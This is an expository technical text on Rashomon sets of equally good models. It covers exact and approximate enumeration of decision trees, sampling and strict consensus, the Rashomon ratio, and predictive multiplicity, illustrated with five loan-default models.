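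TreeFARMS uses branch and bound, which builds trees from the top down and discards an unfinished tree once no way of finishing it could be good enough. Suppose the lowest objective is 0.20 and the tolerance is 5%, so the threshold is 0.21. An unfinished tree has four leaves, each with a penalty of 0.01, and the three finished leaves already misclassify 18% of all cases. Its objective will be at least 0.22 even if the rest of the tree makes no errors, so the program discards it and every tree that could grow from it. The bound also counts errors that no tree can avoid. If 12 cases have the same answer to every question, but seven had one outcome and five had the other, any tree misclassifies at least five of them.

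Programs that search for a single best tree already worked like this, but they discard anything that can't beat the best tree found so far. TreeFARMS keeps anything that could come within the tolerance, so it has much more to store. It saves space by using a graph in which each node represents a group of cases. Smokers over 60 are the same group whether a tree splits on smoking or age first, so the program solves that group once. For each group, the graph records the acceptable predictions and the acceptable pairs of subtrees, and it combines subtrees that have the same objective value. If a question has 1,000 acceptable subtrees on each side and all the pairs are within the threshold, the graph stores 2,000 subtrees to represent a million trees.

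Even so, the set can be too big to list. For the COMPAS data on reoffending, with a penalty of 0.005 and a tolerance of 15%, it has about $10^{12}$ trees. A program can still use the graph to draw trees from such a set uniformly at random.

One search can also cover many slightly different data sets. Xin and colleagues proved the result on removing training cases that Edelhertz and colleagues relied on. If $m$ of $n$ cases are removed and the lowest objective on the full data is $L$, every tree within a proportional tolerance $\varepsilon'$ on the remaining cases is also within

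$$\varepsilon' + \frac{(2+\varepsilon')\,m}{nL}$$

on the full data. With 1,000 cases and a lowest objective of 0.20, a search with a tolerance of about 15% finds every tree that would be within 5% after the loss of any ten cases. A statement true of all the trees in that search doesn't depend on any ten people in the sample.

The main drawback of TreeFARMS is that the user must choose the tolerance in advance. If the tolerance is too large, the program may run out of time or memory, and the trees it has found by then may not include the best ones. SORTD, an exact successor by Elif Arslan and colleagues, lists the trees from best to worst. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* gives an example of how it combines subtrees. If the two best subtrees on the left of a question have objectives of 0.10 and 0.40, and the two best on the right have 0.10 and 0.32, the best combination has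 an objective of 0.20. The next-best combination uses the second-best subtree on one side, which gives 0.50 or 0.42, so the program returns 0.42 and keeps 0.50 in a queue. It computes more subtrees only when it needs them.

Because of this order, if SORTD stops early, the models it has already listed form a complete Rashomon set for some smaller tolerance, except for possible ties at the last value. Their consensus is therefore correct for that tolerance.

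SORTD was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS in tests on 30 data sets and used about a tenth of the memory. Part of the gain comes from a shortcut for trees of depth two. The program counts how often each pair of features occurs together among the positive cases and among the negative ones, then calculates the errors of every such tree from these counts by subtraction. But SORTD accepts only yes-or-no features, and its running time still grows very quickly with tree depth.

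Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, gave up exactness for speed. They had noticed that in good trees, the questions near the leaves are usually the ones a greedy method, which doesn't look ahead, would pick. Their program RESPLIT searches thoroughly near the top of the tree, assuming greedy choices below, and then runs TreeFARMS on the small problems at the bottom. On six data sets, it calculated the Rashomon Importance Distribution roughly 8 to 74 times faster, and the resulting importances correlated with the exact ones at 0.93 or higher.

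RESPLIT is less reliable for a strict consensus, where one wrongly included tree can remove a true statement and one missing tree can leave a false one in. On data about HIV, only 243 of the 460 trees RESPLIT returned belonged to the true set, although nearly all the others were within 0.01 of belonging.

### PRAXIS

Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, present a much faster approximation. It measures a tree's cost as its number of errors plus a fixed number for each leaf, and treats the highest acceptable cost as a budget to divide among the branches. The search has five steps:

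1. A quick method, the proxy, builds one good tree for all the data. The budget is the cost of this tree times $1+\varepsilon$.
2. Starting with the group of all cases, the program keeps each single-leaf prediction with a cost within the budget.
3. It then tries every question. The proxy builds a tree for each of the two groups that the question creates. If these two trees together cost more than the budget, the program drops the question.
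4. If the question survives, the program searches the left group with the budget that remains after paying for the proxy's tree on the right. It then searches the right group with what remains after paying for the best tree it found on the left.
5. If the search on the right found a cheaper tree than the proxy's, the left group can have a larger budget, and the program searches it again. This continues until neither budget grows.

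Searching a group means repeating steps 2 to 5 on it until the tree reaches its maximum depth or the budget is too small for two leaves.

For example, if the proxy's first tree has an objective of 200 and the tolerance is 5%, the budget is 210. The search drops a question whose two proxy trees have objectives of 100 and 130, because they total 230. It keeps one whose proxy trees have objectives of 90 and 115, and gives the left group a budget of 210 − 115 = 95. If the best tree there has an objective of 88, the right group gets 210 − 88 = 122. If the search on the right then finds a tree with an objective of 110, the left group's budget rises to 210 − 110 = 100.

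The default proxy tries each possible first question, completes both sides greedily, and keeps the question with the lowest total. It then repeats this process within each side.

TreeFARMS never loses a member, because its bound is a cost that no tree can beat. PRAXIS compares the budget with the cost of trees it has actually built, and cheaper ones may exist. The question with proxy trees at 100 and 130 might have led to a tree that costs 208. PRAXIS therefore returns only trees within its budget but may miss some. (The first budget may be slightly too generous if the proxy's tree isn't the best, and the program can correct this at the end by filtering the list.)

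With a larger budget, PRAXIS misses fewer trees. If the proxy's objective value is never more than 2% above the lowest possible value for any group of cases in a good tree, raising the budget by 2% is enough to recover that tree. But measuring how far the proxy is above the minimum requires the slow search that PRAXIS is meant to avoid.

In return, Heile and colleagues can guarantee that the running time is at most proportional to

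$$|R|\; n\, k^3 d^3$$

where $|R|$ is the number of trees in the Rashomon set, $n$ the number of cases, $k$ the number of features and $d$ the maximum depth. The work per good tree is therefore modest. In the worst case, the time per tree for TreeFARMS, SORTD and RESPLIT grows exponentially. These are some of the times for trees of depth five, with a penalty of 0.02 and a tolerance of 3%:

| Data | Cases | Features | TreeFARMS | SORTD | RESPLIT | PRAXIS |
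|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 s | 7 s | 12 s | 0.1 s |
| Bank | 45,211 | 97 | did not finish | 30 min | 3 min | 2 s |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | did not finish | 34 h | 43 min | 35 s |
| Higgs | 11 million | 84 | did not finish | did not finish | did not finish | 40 min |

A program counts as not finishing if it needed more than 90 hours or 200 GB of memory.

Heile and colleagues also measured recall, the share of the true set that PRAXIS finds, on 22 data sets where an exact program could list the set. With a penalty of 0.02, average recall rounded to 100% on 20 of them and was at least 99.4% on the other two. With a penalty of 0.005, which allows larger trees, average recall was never below 98.4%. They conclude that the missing trees are unlikely to change the results of later analyses.

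That conclusion is safe for averages but less so for unanimity, because a single missing tree can be the one that disagrees. The missing trees also aren't a random selection, because they contain a question that scored poorly on the proxy. They may well be the unusual trees that break a consensus about which questions appear in every good tree. An exact program is still the better choice for a strict consensus when it can finish.

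### Testing one statement without a list

El-Yaniv and Wiener tested a prediction by forcing a model to contradict it and measuring how much the error rose. The same check works for any statement about a model. If the best model that violates the statement has too high a loss to be in the set, the statement is true of every member.

*Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization* (Bonasera and Pisinger, 2026) applies this idea to decisions such as how much a restaurant should order for tomorrow. A regression tree, which predicts a number, puts tomorrow in a leaf with similar past days, and the restaurant plans for the demand on those days. Two trees that group tomorrow with the same past days support the same decision, however much they differ elsewhere, so the program only needs to consider groups of days. For each proposed order, it looks for the lowest-loss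 tree whose group would make the order miss its cost target. If that tree's loss is within the tolerance, the program adds the group to its list of conditions and proposes another order.

The program also looks for the order that holds up under the largest tolerance, which is like choosing the statement with the highest Bremer support. On real restaurant data, these orders tolerated 17.6% more excess loss on average than orders based on the best tree alone. Their average cost was 8.3% lower in the worst 10% of outcomes and did not differ significantly overall.

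### Additive models and mixtures of classes

Additive models are nearly as convenient as linear ones. When they predict a category, the loss is only approximately quadratic near the best model, so the Rashomon set is approximately an ellipsoid. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) adjusts an ellipsoid numerically to make it as large as possible while still containing mostly good models. On credit data from the company FICO, enlarging this ellipsoid by about 5% was enough to cover the true set, judging from points sampled on its surface.

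The paper advises against enlarging the ellipsoid in practice, because this lets in models that aren't good enough. For a strict consensus I would enlarge it anyway. If the enlarged ellipsoid covers the whole set, any statement that is true throughout the ellipsoid is true of every member of the set. The only drawback is that we miss some statements that are true of every member but not of the extra models.

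A mixture of model classes has no such geometry. *CASHomon Sets* searches over the settings of several learning algorithms, including boosted trees, neural networks, and support vector machines (which separate categories with a boundary as far as possible from the nearest cases). It draws 8,000 settings for each algorithm, or 48,000 in total when the features are all yes-or-no. Testing one setting means training 100 models on different parts of the data, so the program tests only some settings. From the results it predicts the loss of the others, with a margin of uncertainty, and sorts them into good, not good and undecided. The cut-off for a good setting depends on the lowest loss, which is also unknown, so the program also keeps a list of settings that might be the best. It then tests whichever setting would most reduce the uncertainty about both the sorting and this list. Averaged over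 nine data sets, it identified the good settings more accurately than the alternative methods did.

For one version of the COMPAS data, the mixed set of good models included 178 boosted-tree models, 66 neural networks and 33 decision trees grown by a standard greedy method. In the Rashomon set that TreeFARMS found, most trees gave the feature "no prior offences" either almost no importance or almost the maximum. Most models in the mixed set gave it between 25% and 60% of the maximum. However, the mixed set has only one fitted model for each setting, so it is a small selection from each class.

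### Sampling neural networks

The most common way to find members of the set for neural networks is to train the same design many times from different random starting weights and reject any network whose loss is too high (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026, *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*). This is slow, and the sample depends on what researchers vary. Lockfisch and colleagues started all their networks from one network already trained on everyday photographs and randomized only the last layer, so their sample probably covers a small part of the set.

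A second method, adversarial weight perturbation, starts from a trained network and adjusts its weights to push the prediction for one case towards each possible answer in turn, while keeping the overall loss within the tolerance. This searches directly for disagreement, but it requires new training for every case.

The third method, which takes the least computation, applies dropout to a network after training. It switches off random units or multiplies the weights by random noise, and each draw gives a slightly different network. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) reports that this was 20 to 5,000 times faster than the alternatives and better at finding disagreement between predictions. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it because it can generate large sets of near-equivalent networks with little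 computation.

Dropout needs a model with many weights. In the earlier linear example, with weights of 1 and 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.05, switching off the smaller weight raises the loss by 0.25 and switching off the larger one raises it by 1, so the only member this kind of dropout can find is the original model. In a large network, switching off a few units may hardly change the loss, and the paper proves that, with a carefully chosen dropout rate, dropout networks are very likely to be members as the number of weights grows. But they are all variants of one trained network. I expect them to share much of its internal structure, so their agreement about how a network works inside is weak evidence about networks trained separately.

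Apicella and colleagues (September 2026) used their pools of 100 networks to measure how the source of randomness affects the sample. Some pools varied only the starting weights, only the order of the data or only the dropout, and another varied all three. In each pool, they counted the networks within a tolerance of the pool's best.

On the three tabular data sets, varying the order of the data usually gave the largest Rashomon sets. Varying the starting weights usually gave the smallest, because it spread the accuracies more widely, but the models in these smaller sets disagreed more in their predictions and in which inputs they relied on. Varying all three sources together gave results close to those from varying the starting weights alone. On the two image data sets, the choice of source made much less difference.

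So the size of a sampled set is a poor indicator of how much its members disagree. A researcher who varies only the order of the data could collect many good networks and find a broad consensus that would no longer hold once networks trained from new starting weights were added.

Apicella and colleagues chose pools of 100 networks after checking how stable the share of good networks was. When they resampled their results, this share typically had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points with 10 networks and 3 points with 100. A pool of 100 is large enough to estimate the share, but it may be too small to establish a strict consensus, which depends on the rarest members.

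### What a partial search does to the consensus

A statement that is true of every model in a set is also true of every model in a sample from that set. The strict consensus of a sample therefore contains everything in the strict consensus of the full set, and possibly more. In the same way, an unfinished search for evolutionary trees leaves too many groups in their strict consensus.

How much it overstates depends on how rare the dissenters are. If a share $q$ of the members violate a statement, $n$ independent uniform draws all miss them with probability $(1-q)^n$:

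| Members that dissent | 10 draws | 100 draws | 300 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

An analyst who tests many statements will wrongly accept some of them. If 200 statements are each false for 1% of the members, none belongs in the strict consensus, but on average about 73 of them will hold for every member in a random sample of 100.

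If all $n$ sampled models agree, the 95% upper limit on the share of the set that disagrees is about $3/n$, once $n$ is reasonably large. This is 3% for 100 draws and 6% for 50. For the four networks in Laberge's example, the exact limit is 53%, so their agreement doesn't establish that even a majority of the set agrees. Of the $10^{12}$ trees for COMPAS, nearly 30 billion could disagree even if 100 sampled trees all agreed. Such a sample shows only that at least 97% of the trees probably agree, which is a much weaker claim than strict consensus.

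Estimating an average takes far fewer models. In tests of SORTD, the five most important variables across the best 100 trees largely matched those across the best 10,000 on 26 of 29 data sets.

These calculations assume uniform draws, which TreeFARMS can provide for decision trees. Training runs aren't uniform. On Monk2, a small standard test problem, TreeFARMS found about 100 million good trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, a Bayesian sampling method found 488 distinct trees. Methods that refit trees on random subsets of the data found around 20,000, and most of the trees from all these methods weren't good enough to belong to the set. Nobody can make the same comparison for neural networks, but there is no reason to expect training to sample them evenly. If 1% of the good networks dissent and training reaches them a tenth as often as their share suggests, 100 runs miss them all 90% of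 the time, not 37%. (Training could also favour the dissenters, in which case the table is too pessimistic.)

Searching directly for good models that violate a statement is therefore a better use of computing time than more random runs. One such model is enough to remove the statement from the consensus. A search that finds none proves that the statement belongs to the consensus only if the search is exact, as in Bonasera and Pisinger's method. For neural networks, a failed search is evidence, and its strength depends on how thorough the search was.

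The argument about subsets holds only if the sampled models belong to the set. Apicella and colleagues compare each network with the best in its pool, because nobody knows the best possible network. If a much better one exists, some networks in the pool aren't within the tolerance of it. Statements that hold for every true member of the set might then fail for those networks, and the sample would understate the consensus.

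Exact programs have the same problem with models outside their class. PRAXIS and SORTD search only trees up to a chosen depth, built from yes-or-no features, so age or income must first be turned into questions such as "over 60?". A deeper tree, or one that splits age at a different value, might contradict everything that the listed trees agree on. If the wider class contains no model with a lower loss, using it can only remove statements from those on which all the models agree. If it does contain a better model, the loss cut-off falls, and some or all of the original trees may no longer qualify. For two of the data sets in *CASHomon Sets*, on breast cancer and on cars, none of the optimised sparse trees was accurate enough to belong to the mixed set.

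## What the number of equally good models measures

A program that lists every good model also counts them, and papers often report the count as a finding. A large count does not by itself show that the good models disagree, and the share of them with some property is not necessarily the chance that the deployed model has it.

### Counts, ratios and patterns

The count is the number of models in the Rashomon set, or their volume if the class is continuous. The Rashomon ratio divides it by the size of the whole class:

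$$\text{Rashomon ratio} = \frac{|R(\varepsilon)|}{|F|}$$

In the example of five species, two of the 105 possible trees tied, so the ratio is 1.9%. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) also lets the analyst give some models more weight than others. The ratio is then the probability that a model drawn according to those weights belongs to the Rashomon set. If the class is finite and the weights are equal, this probability is the fraction of models in the set, as in the example.

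The pattern Rashomon ratio counts patterns of predictions instead of models. A pattern is the list of a model's predictions for every case in a data set. The ratio divides the number of distinct patterns among the good models by the number that the whole class can produce. Both numbers are finite even when the class contains infinitely many models. For example, infinitely many straight lines can divide 100 points in a plane into two categories, but they produce only 9,902 patterns if no three points lie on the same line.

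Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, compute the patterns of good linear models. Their program first finds the cases that no good model misclassifies. The strict consensus fixes the predictions for those cases, so the program only has to search combinations of predictions for the rest.

### The argument from many models to a simple one

The ratio is interesting mainly because it might indicate whether a simple, accurate model exists before anyone looks for one. Finding the best simple model is often much harder than fitting a complicated one, so people may not try without some assurance of success. The final version of the 2019 paper, *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, argues that a large ratio can provide that assurance.

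Suppose that a share $r$ of a complicated class is good, and that the class contains $N$ simple models scattered through it at random. The chance that none of the simple models is good is at most $(1-r)^N$. With 100,000 simple models and a share of 0.0053%, this chance is at most 0.5%. If at least one simple model is good, the lowest training loss among the simple models is likely to be close to the population loss of the best complicated one.

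The paper acknowledges that simple models are not a random sample of complicated ones, so it gives a second argument. This one assumes that similar models have similar losses and that every good complicated model has a simple model within some distance δ. If the Rashomon set contains many models that are more than 2δ from each other, each has a different simple model within δ, so many simple models have nearly the same loss.

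This is more realistic, but the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about neighbours. Under that assumption, even one good complicated model would have a simple neighbour. The size of the set matters because the neighbour may be slightly worse, and can fall outside the set if the complicated model is near the edge. To guarantee that the set includes a simple model, it must contain a whole ball of radius δ. Rudin, restating the argument, supposes that a large set may contain such a ball. A large volume doesn't guarantee one, because the set could be long and thin.

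Semenova, Rudin and Parr ran five learning algorithms, from logistic regression to boosted trees, on 38 public data sets. They estimated each data set's ratio among decision trees of depth seven, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. Wherever the ratio was relatively large, all five algorithms had training accuracies within about 5 points of each other, so the simpler ones lost little accuracy. Their test accuracies were similarly close to their training accuracies. All five algorithms also did well on some data sets with small ratios.

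### Above 10%, or 10⁻³⁷ per cent?

Later papers describe the size of these ratios very differently. Parikh cites the study for ratios above 10%, while Heile and colleagues cite it for ratios of about 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ per cent. The smaller figures match what the study reports for its "large" ratios. They are so small mainly because of how the study defines the class and samples from it.

A full tree of depth seven has 128 leaves. With two possible predictions per leaf, a tree with fixed questions can have $2^{128}$ different sets of predictions, nearly all of them absurd. For each split of the data, the researchers drew 250,000 trees with random questions, but gave every leaf the more common outcome among its training cases rather than sampling its prediction. They checked how many of the trees were good, then multiplied that share by $2^{-128}$, or about $2.94 \times 10^{-37}$ per cent, to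 allow for all the other predictions the leaves could have made.

Dividing the published ratios by this factor recovers the share of sampled trees that were good:

| Data | Published ratio | Share of sampled trees that were good |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 2.94 × 10⁻³⁷ % | 100% |
| Voting | 2.22 × 10⁻³⁷ % | 75% |
| HTRU 2 (pulsar candidates) | 1.75 × 10⁻³⁷ % | 59% |
| Mammographic masses | 1.37 × 10⁻³⁷ % | 47% |
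| Banknote | 8.9 × 10⁻⁴¹ % | 0.03% |

A ratio above 10% is therefore correct for several data sets if the class contains only trees whose leaves follow the data, but it is far off for the paper's class, which allows any predictions.

For the credit-card data, every sampled tree was good. A tree that predicts the more common outcome in each leaf does at least as well on the training data as a trivial rule that always predicts the more common outcome overall. So every such tree is guaranteed to be good whenever the trivial rule is within 5 points of the best model, and a large ratio may only mean that no model beats that rule by much.

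The published figures are also underestimates for the class with free predictions, because they count at most one set of predictions per set of questions. One of the data sets has 100 irises, so at least 28 of a tree's 128 leaves contain none. Changing the predictions in those leaves gives at least $2^{28}$, or 268 million, trees with the same training error, but the estimate counts only one of them. Semenova, Rudin and Parr say that a different sampling method could have given ratios of a different size. The figures are better suited to comparing data sets, which they say was their aim.

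The argument for simple models depends heavily on the choice of class. Taking the mammography figures at face value, a ratio of 47% means that nine randomly scattered simple models would give a 99.5% chance that at least one is good. With the published ratio, the same chance would require about $4 \times 10^{39}$ models. The published ratios are far too small for the theorem to be useful, so the support for the argument comes from the similar accuracy of the five algorithms.

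### Noise

Semenova and colleagues offer an explanation of why ratios are often large, which runs from noise in the outcomes to the analyst's choice of class:

1. Noise makes the loss vary more from case to case. If a model errs on a share $e$ of cases and noise flips each outcome with probability ρ, its new error is $(1-2\rho)e+\rho$. With 20% of outcomes flipped, an error of 10% becomes 26%, and the variance of the loss, $e(1-e)$, rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
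2. Training error then becomes a poorer guide to error on new cases.
3. Analysts notice the gap on held-out data and switch to a simpler class. In the experiments, held-out data favoured shallower trees as the noise increased.
4. Good models make up a larger share of the simpler class.

The last step holds because the number of bad models grows faster than the number of good ones as a class expands. A full tree of depth three can assign predictions to its leaves in 256 ways, and a full tree of depth four can do so in 65,536. The ratio fell on 14 data sets as tree depth rose from one to seven, and the pattern ratio of linear models fell on six data sets as the number of features rose from one to four.

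Semenova and colleagues also prove the last step for trees, but they assume that each leaf of a good tree classifies at least $\varepsilon n$ more cases correctly than incorrectly, where $n$ is the number of cases. With a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of 5%, no tree with more than 20 leaves can meet this condition, so the proof cannot cover the trees of depth seven in the earlier study. The evidence for such trees is experimental.

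Along this path, the ratio can rise while the number of good models falls. This happens in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Noise in the inputs acts like a stronger penalty, which shrinks the Rashomon set but shrinks the class of reasonable models faster. For example, if the table of inputs has two singular values of 1, raising the penalty from 0.1 to 1 cuts the volume of the set by 45% and multiplies the ratio by 5.5.

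Noise can also enlarge the set when the class stays the same. By the formula in step 1, flipping a fraction $\rho$ of outcomes multiplies the expected difference between two models' errors by $1-2\rho$. With 20% of outcomes flipped, a tolerance of 0.01 admits models whose error was up to 0.017 above the best model's before the flipping. Semenova and colleagues added up to 25% noise to 12 data sets, listed the good trees of depth four, and found that the numbers of trees and patterns both rose on average. They say the evidence linking noise to these measures is still mostly experimental.

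But a large ratio doesn't require noise. The table includes the voting and pulsar data, which are fairly clean. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* also considers models that separate two bell-shaped groups with a single threshold. The set of good thresholds was smallest when the groups' averages were about two standard deviations apart. When the groups are further apart, many thresholds between them work well, and when they overlap more, many thresholds work about equally badly.

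A large ratio on noisy data is consistent with the finding that simple models often do well on such data. Rudin adds the condition that simple functions must represent the complicated class well enough. Parikh notes that if a complicated function determines the outcomes without noise, the Rashomon set tends to be small and choosing a simpler model reduces accuracy.

### Many models can agree, and two can disagree

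Suppose all the good trees make the same predictions for 99% of cases, and the other 1% fall into ten leaves with 0.1% of cases each. If the tolerance allows either prediction in each of the ten leaves, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ good trees, and no two differ on more than 1% of cases. Another Rashomon set might have just two models, each wrong about a different 10% of cases, so that they are equally accurate but disagree on 20% of cases.

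The strict consensus of the 1,024 models covers 99% of cases, while the strict consensus of the two models covers 80%. An eleventh small leaf would double the number of models but make them disagree on only another 0.1% of cases. Counting patterns instead of models doesn't help, because all 1,024 models have different patterns.

Semenova and colleagues make the same point, and propose measuring the share of cases on which two patterns differ, averaged over all pairs, including each pattern paired with itself. This average is 0.5% for the 1,024 models and 10% for the two. Calculating such measures of predictive disagreement requires the models' predictions, which can't be worked out from the number of models.

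### Duplicate models

The count also depends on what makes two models different. Suppose a tree should predict "yes" only if two features are both present. It can ask about either feature first, and the two versions give the same answer for every possible case. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, call such trees predictively equivalent. They used TreeFARMS to list the good trees of depth up to three on four data sets, with a tolerance of 0.02, and counted how many different functions the trees computed:

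| Data | Good trees | Without pointless last questions | Different functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Coupons | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Breast cancer | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

(A last question is pointless if both answers lead to the same prediction. The numbers are averages over five splits of each data set.)

Removing duplicates changes comparisons between datasets as well as totals. COMPAS has 19 times as many good trees as the coupon data, but 39 times as many good functions.

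Duplicates also distort averages over trees, such as the Rashomon Importance Distribution. On synthetic data with known importances, McTavish and colleagues found that keeping one tree per function brought the distribution 22–23% closer to the truth for each of the three variables.

Including several trees that compute the same function doesn't change a strict consensus about predictions, but it can change a consensus about how the trees work. Suppose every good function can be written as a tree that splits on age first. An analyst who kept only those trees would find that they all agree on the first split, but adding one tree that computes the same function and starts with a different split would end that agreement.

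McTavish and colleagues detect duplicates by turning each tree into a logical formula and simplifying it with the standard Quine-McCluskey method. Marques-Silva (2025) shows in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* that this approach takes exponential time and memory for some trees, and that it can give wrong answers unless two conditions hold. Comparing the trees' patterns of predictions on the data is easier, but it can merge trees that aren't equivalent, because two trees may agree on every case in the data and differ on a combination of features that none of those cases has.

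Neural networks have duplicates too, since reordering $n$ hidden units can produce up to $n!$ copies of the same network. Within a single design, nearly every network has the same number of copies, so they inflate the count but largely cancel out of the ratio. They do not cancel when comparing designs, because a layer of 20 units has about 670 billion times as many orderings as a layer of ten.

The Rashomon ratio also depends on the list of features. On breast-cancer data, Semenova, Rudin and Parr found that adding features of pure noise lowered the ratio, while adding copies of the six most useful features raised it, even though the copies allowed no new predictions.

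### Volume depends on the coordinates

In a continuous class, there are no separate models to count, and the volume depends on which numbers describe a model. Suppose a model of how quickly a drug leaves the blood can have any half-life between 1 and 100 hours, and only half-lives between 1 and 2 hours fit the data well. Measured by half-life, the good models fill 1 of 99 hours, a ratio of 1%. If we instead describe each model by its rate, the reciprocal of the half-life, the class runs from 0.01 to 1 and the good models from 0.5 to 1, a ratio of 51%. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio is 15%.

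These are the same models with the same predictions, so the data can't determine which ratio is right. Weighting the models, as Semenova, Rudin and Parr allow, makes the choice explicit but doesn't remove it, because a weighting that is uniform over half-lives is not uniform over rates. The strict consensus doesn't depend on this choice, because "the half-life is at most 2 hours" and "the rate is at least 0.5" are the same statement.

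### What a count can report

A Rashomon ratio measures how far the data and the tolerance narrow down a class of models, and it depends on how those models are described. It can be expressed in bits, as with evolutionary trees. The drug data supply 6.6 bits with half-life as the coordinate, but only 1 bit with the rate. A count is therefore most useful for comparing different data or tolerances on the same class, with the same description and the same treatment of duplicates.

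The volume of a Rashomon set may be unrelated to how well its models predict. In ordinary linear regression, the set's size and shape depend on the inputs and the tolerance, while the outcomes affect only where its centre is. Replacing all the house prices in a data set with random numbers would not change the set's volume.

To turn a count into a probability, we also need to know how the model was chosen. Suppose that nine of ten good trees compute the same function, which approves a certain loan, and the tenth computes another, which refuses it. The chance of approval is 90% if the bank picks a tree at random and 50% if it picks one of the two functions at random. It is zero if the bank runs a deterministic algorithm that returns the tenth tree. For neural networks, using volume as a probability assumes that training reaches each function with probability proportional to the volume of weights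 that compute it.

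## How far equally accurate models agree about individual cases

Equally accurate models can give different predictions for the same case, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. For example, one model may reject a loan applicant whom another would approve, and we can't determine whether this is so just by counting the good models. Researchers measure predictive multiplicity in several ways, and the same set of models can show very little disagreement on one measure and a lot on another.

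### Five models and ten borrowers

Suppose a bank has five models that estimate the probability that a borrower will default, and it refuses anyone with a probability of 0.5 or more. These are the estimates for ten past borrowers, along with two measures explained below:

| Person | Outcome | A | B | C | D | E | Viable prediction range | Rashomon capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | repaid | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.10 | 1.00 |
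| 2 | repaid | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 1.03 |
| 3 | defaulted | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.55 to 0.95 | 1.13 |
| 4 | defaulted | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 1.03 |
| 5 | defaulted | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 1.03 |
| 6 | repaid | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 to 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 7 | repaid | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 1.02 |
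| 8 | defaulted | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 1.21 |
| 9 | defaulted | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 1.02 |
| 10 | repaid | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.90 | 1.44 |

All five models are wrong about person 5, and each is wrong about one other person: A about person 6, B about 7, C about 8, D about 9 and E about 10. So each model is 80% accurate, and if no model in the class does better, all five are in the Rashomon set even at a tolerance of zero.

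Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, compare the good models with a baseline $f_0$, the model a developer would normally deploy. Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one good model contradicts the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer switched to another good model:

$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{f\in R(\varepsilon)} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i)\neq f_0(x_i)], \qquad \text{discrepancy} = \max_{f\in R(\varepsilon)}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i)\neq f_0(x_i)]$$

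Here $n$ is the number of cases, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the two predictions for a case differ and 0 otherwise. The flipped predictions counted in ambiguity can come from different models, but those counted in discrepancy must all come from a single model.

With A as the baseline, the decisions for persons 6 to 10 each change under at least one other model, so the ambiguity is 50%. Switching from A to B changes only the decisions for persons 6 and 7, and switching to C, D or E also changes two decisions, so the discrepancy is 20%.

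All five models agree about persons 1 to 5. The share of unanimous cases, which is the share the strict consensus covers, is always 100% minus the ambiguity. Adding members to a strict consensus can shrink this share but never increase it. A and B agree about eight people, and adding C lowers this to seven, D to six, and E to five.

Two models can disagree about a yes-or-no case only if one of them is wrong about it. So if the baseline is wrong about a share $e$ of cases, the discrepancy is at most $2e+\varepsilon$, as Marx and colleagues prove. For the five models this limit is 40%. The actual discrepancy is 20% because they are all wrong about person 5, and a shared error creates no disagreement.

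Ambiguity can be much larger than the disagreement between any two models. Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 cases and four equally accurate linear classifiers, each wrong about a different 25 cases. Any two classifiers disagree about 50 cases, but there is no case on which all four agree, so the ambiguity is 100%. Good accuracy guarantees that any two models agree about many cases, but it doesn't guarantee that all of them agree about even one.

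Both measures depend on the cut-off. Hsu and Calmon (2022) object in *Rashomon Capacity* that probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 then count as a conflict, although the models practically agree. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) instead counts a conflict only if a good model's estimate differs from the baseline's by at least a chosen amount. If the bank chooses 0.3, only persons 3, 8 and 10 have conflicting estimates, and the ambiguity is 30%.

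The viable prediction range runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any good model gives a person. For person 6 the range is only 0.48 to 0.52, yet the decision depends on the model. For person 3 the range is 0.55 to 0.95, and all five models lead to a refusal, although model C gives a chance of default only slightly above even.

Hsu and Calmon's Rashomon capacity turns the spread of predictions for one person into a single number. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far one probability is from another:

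$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

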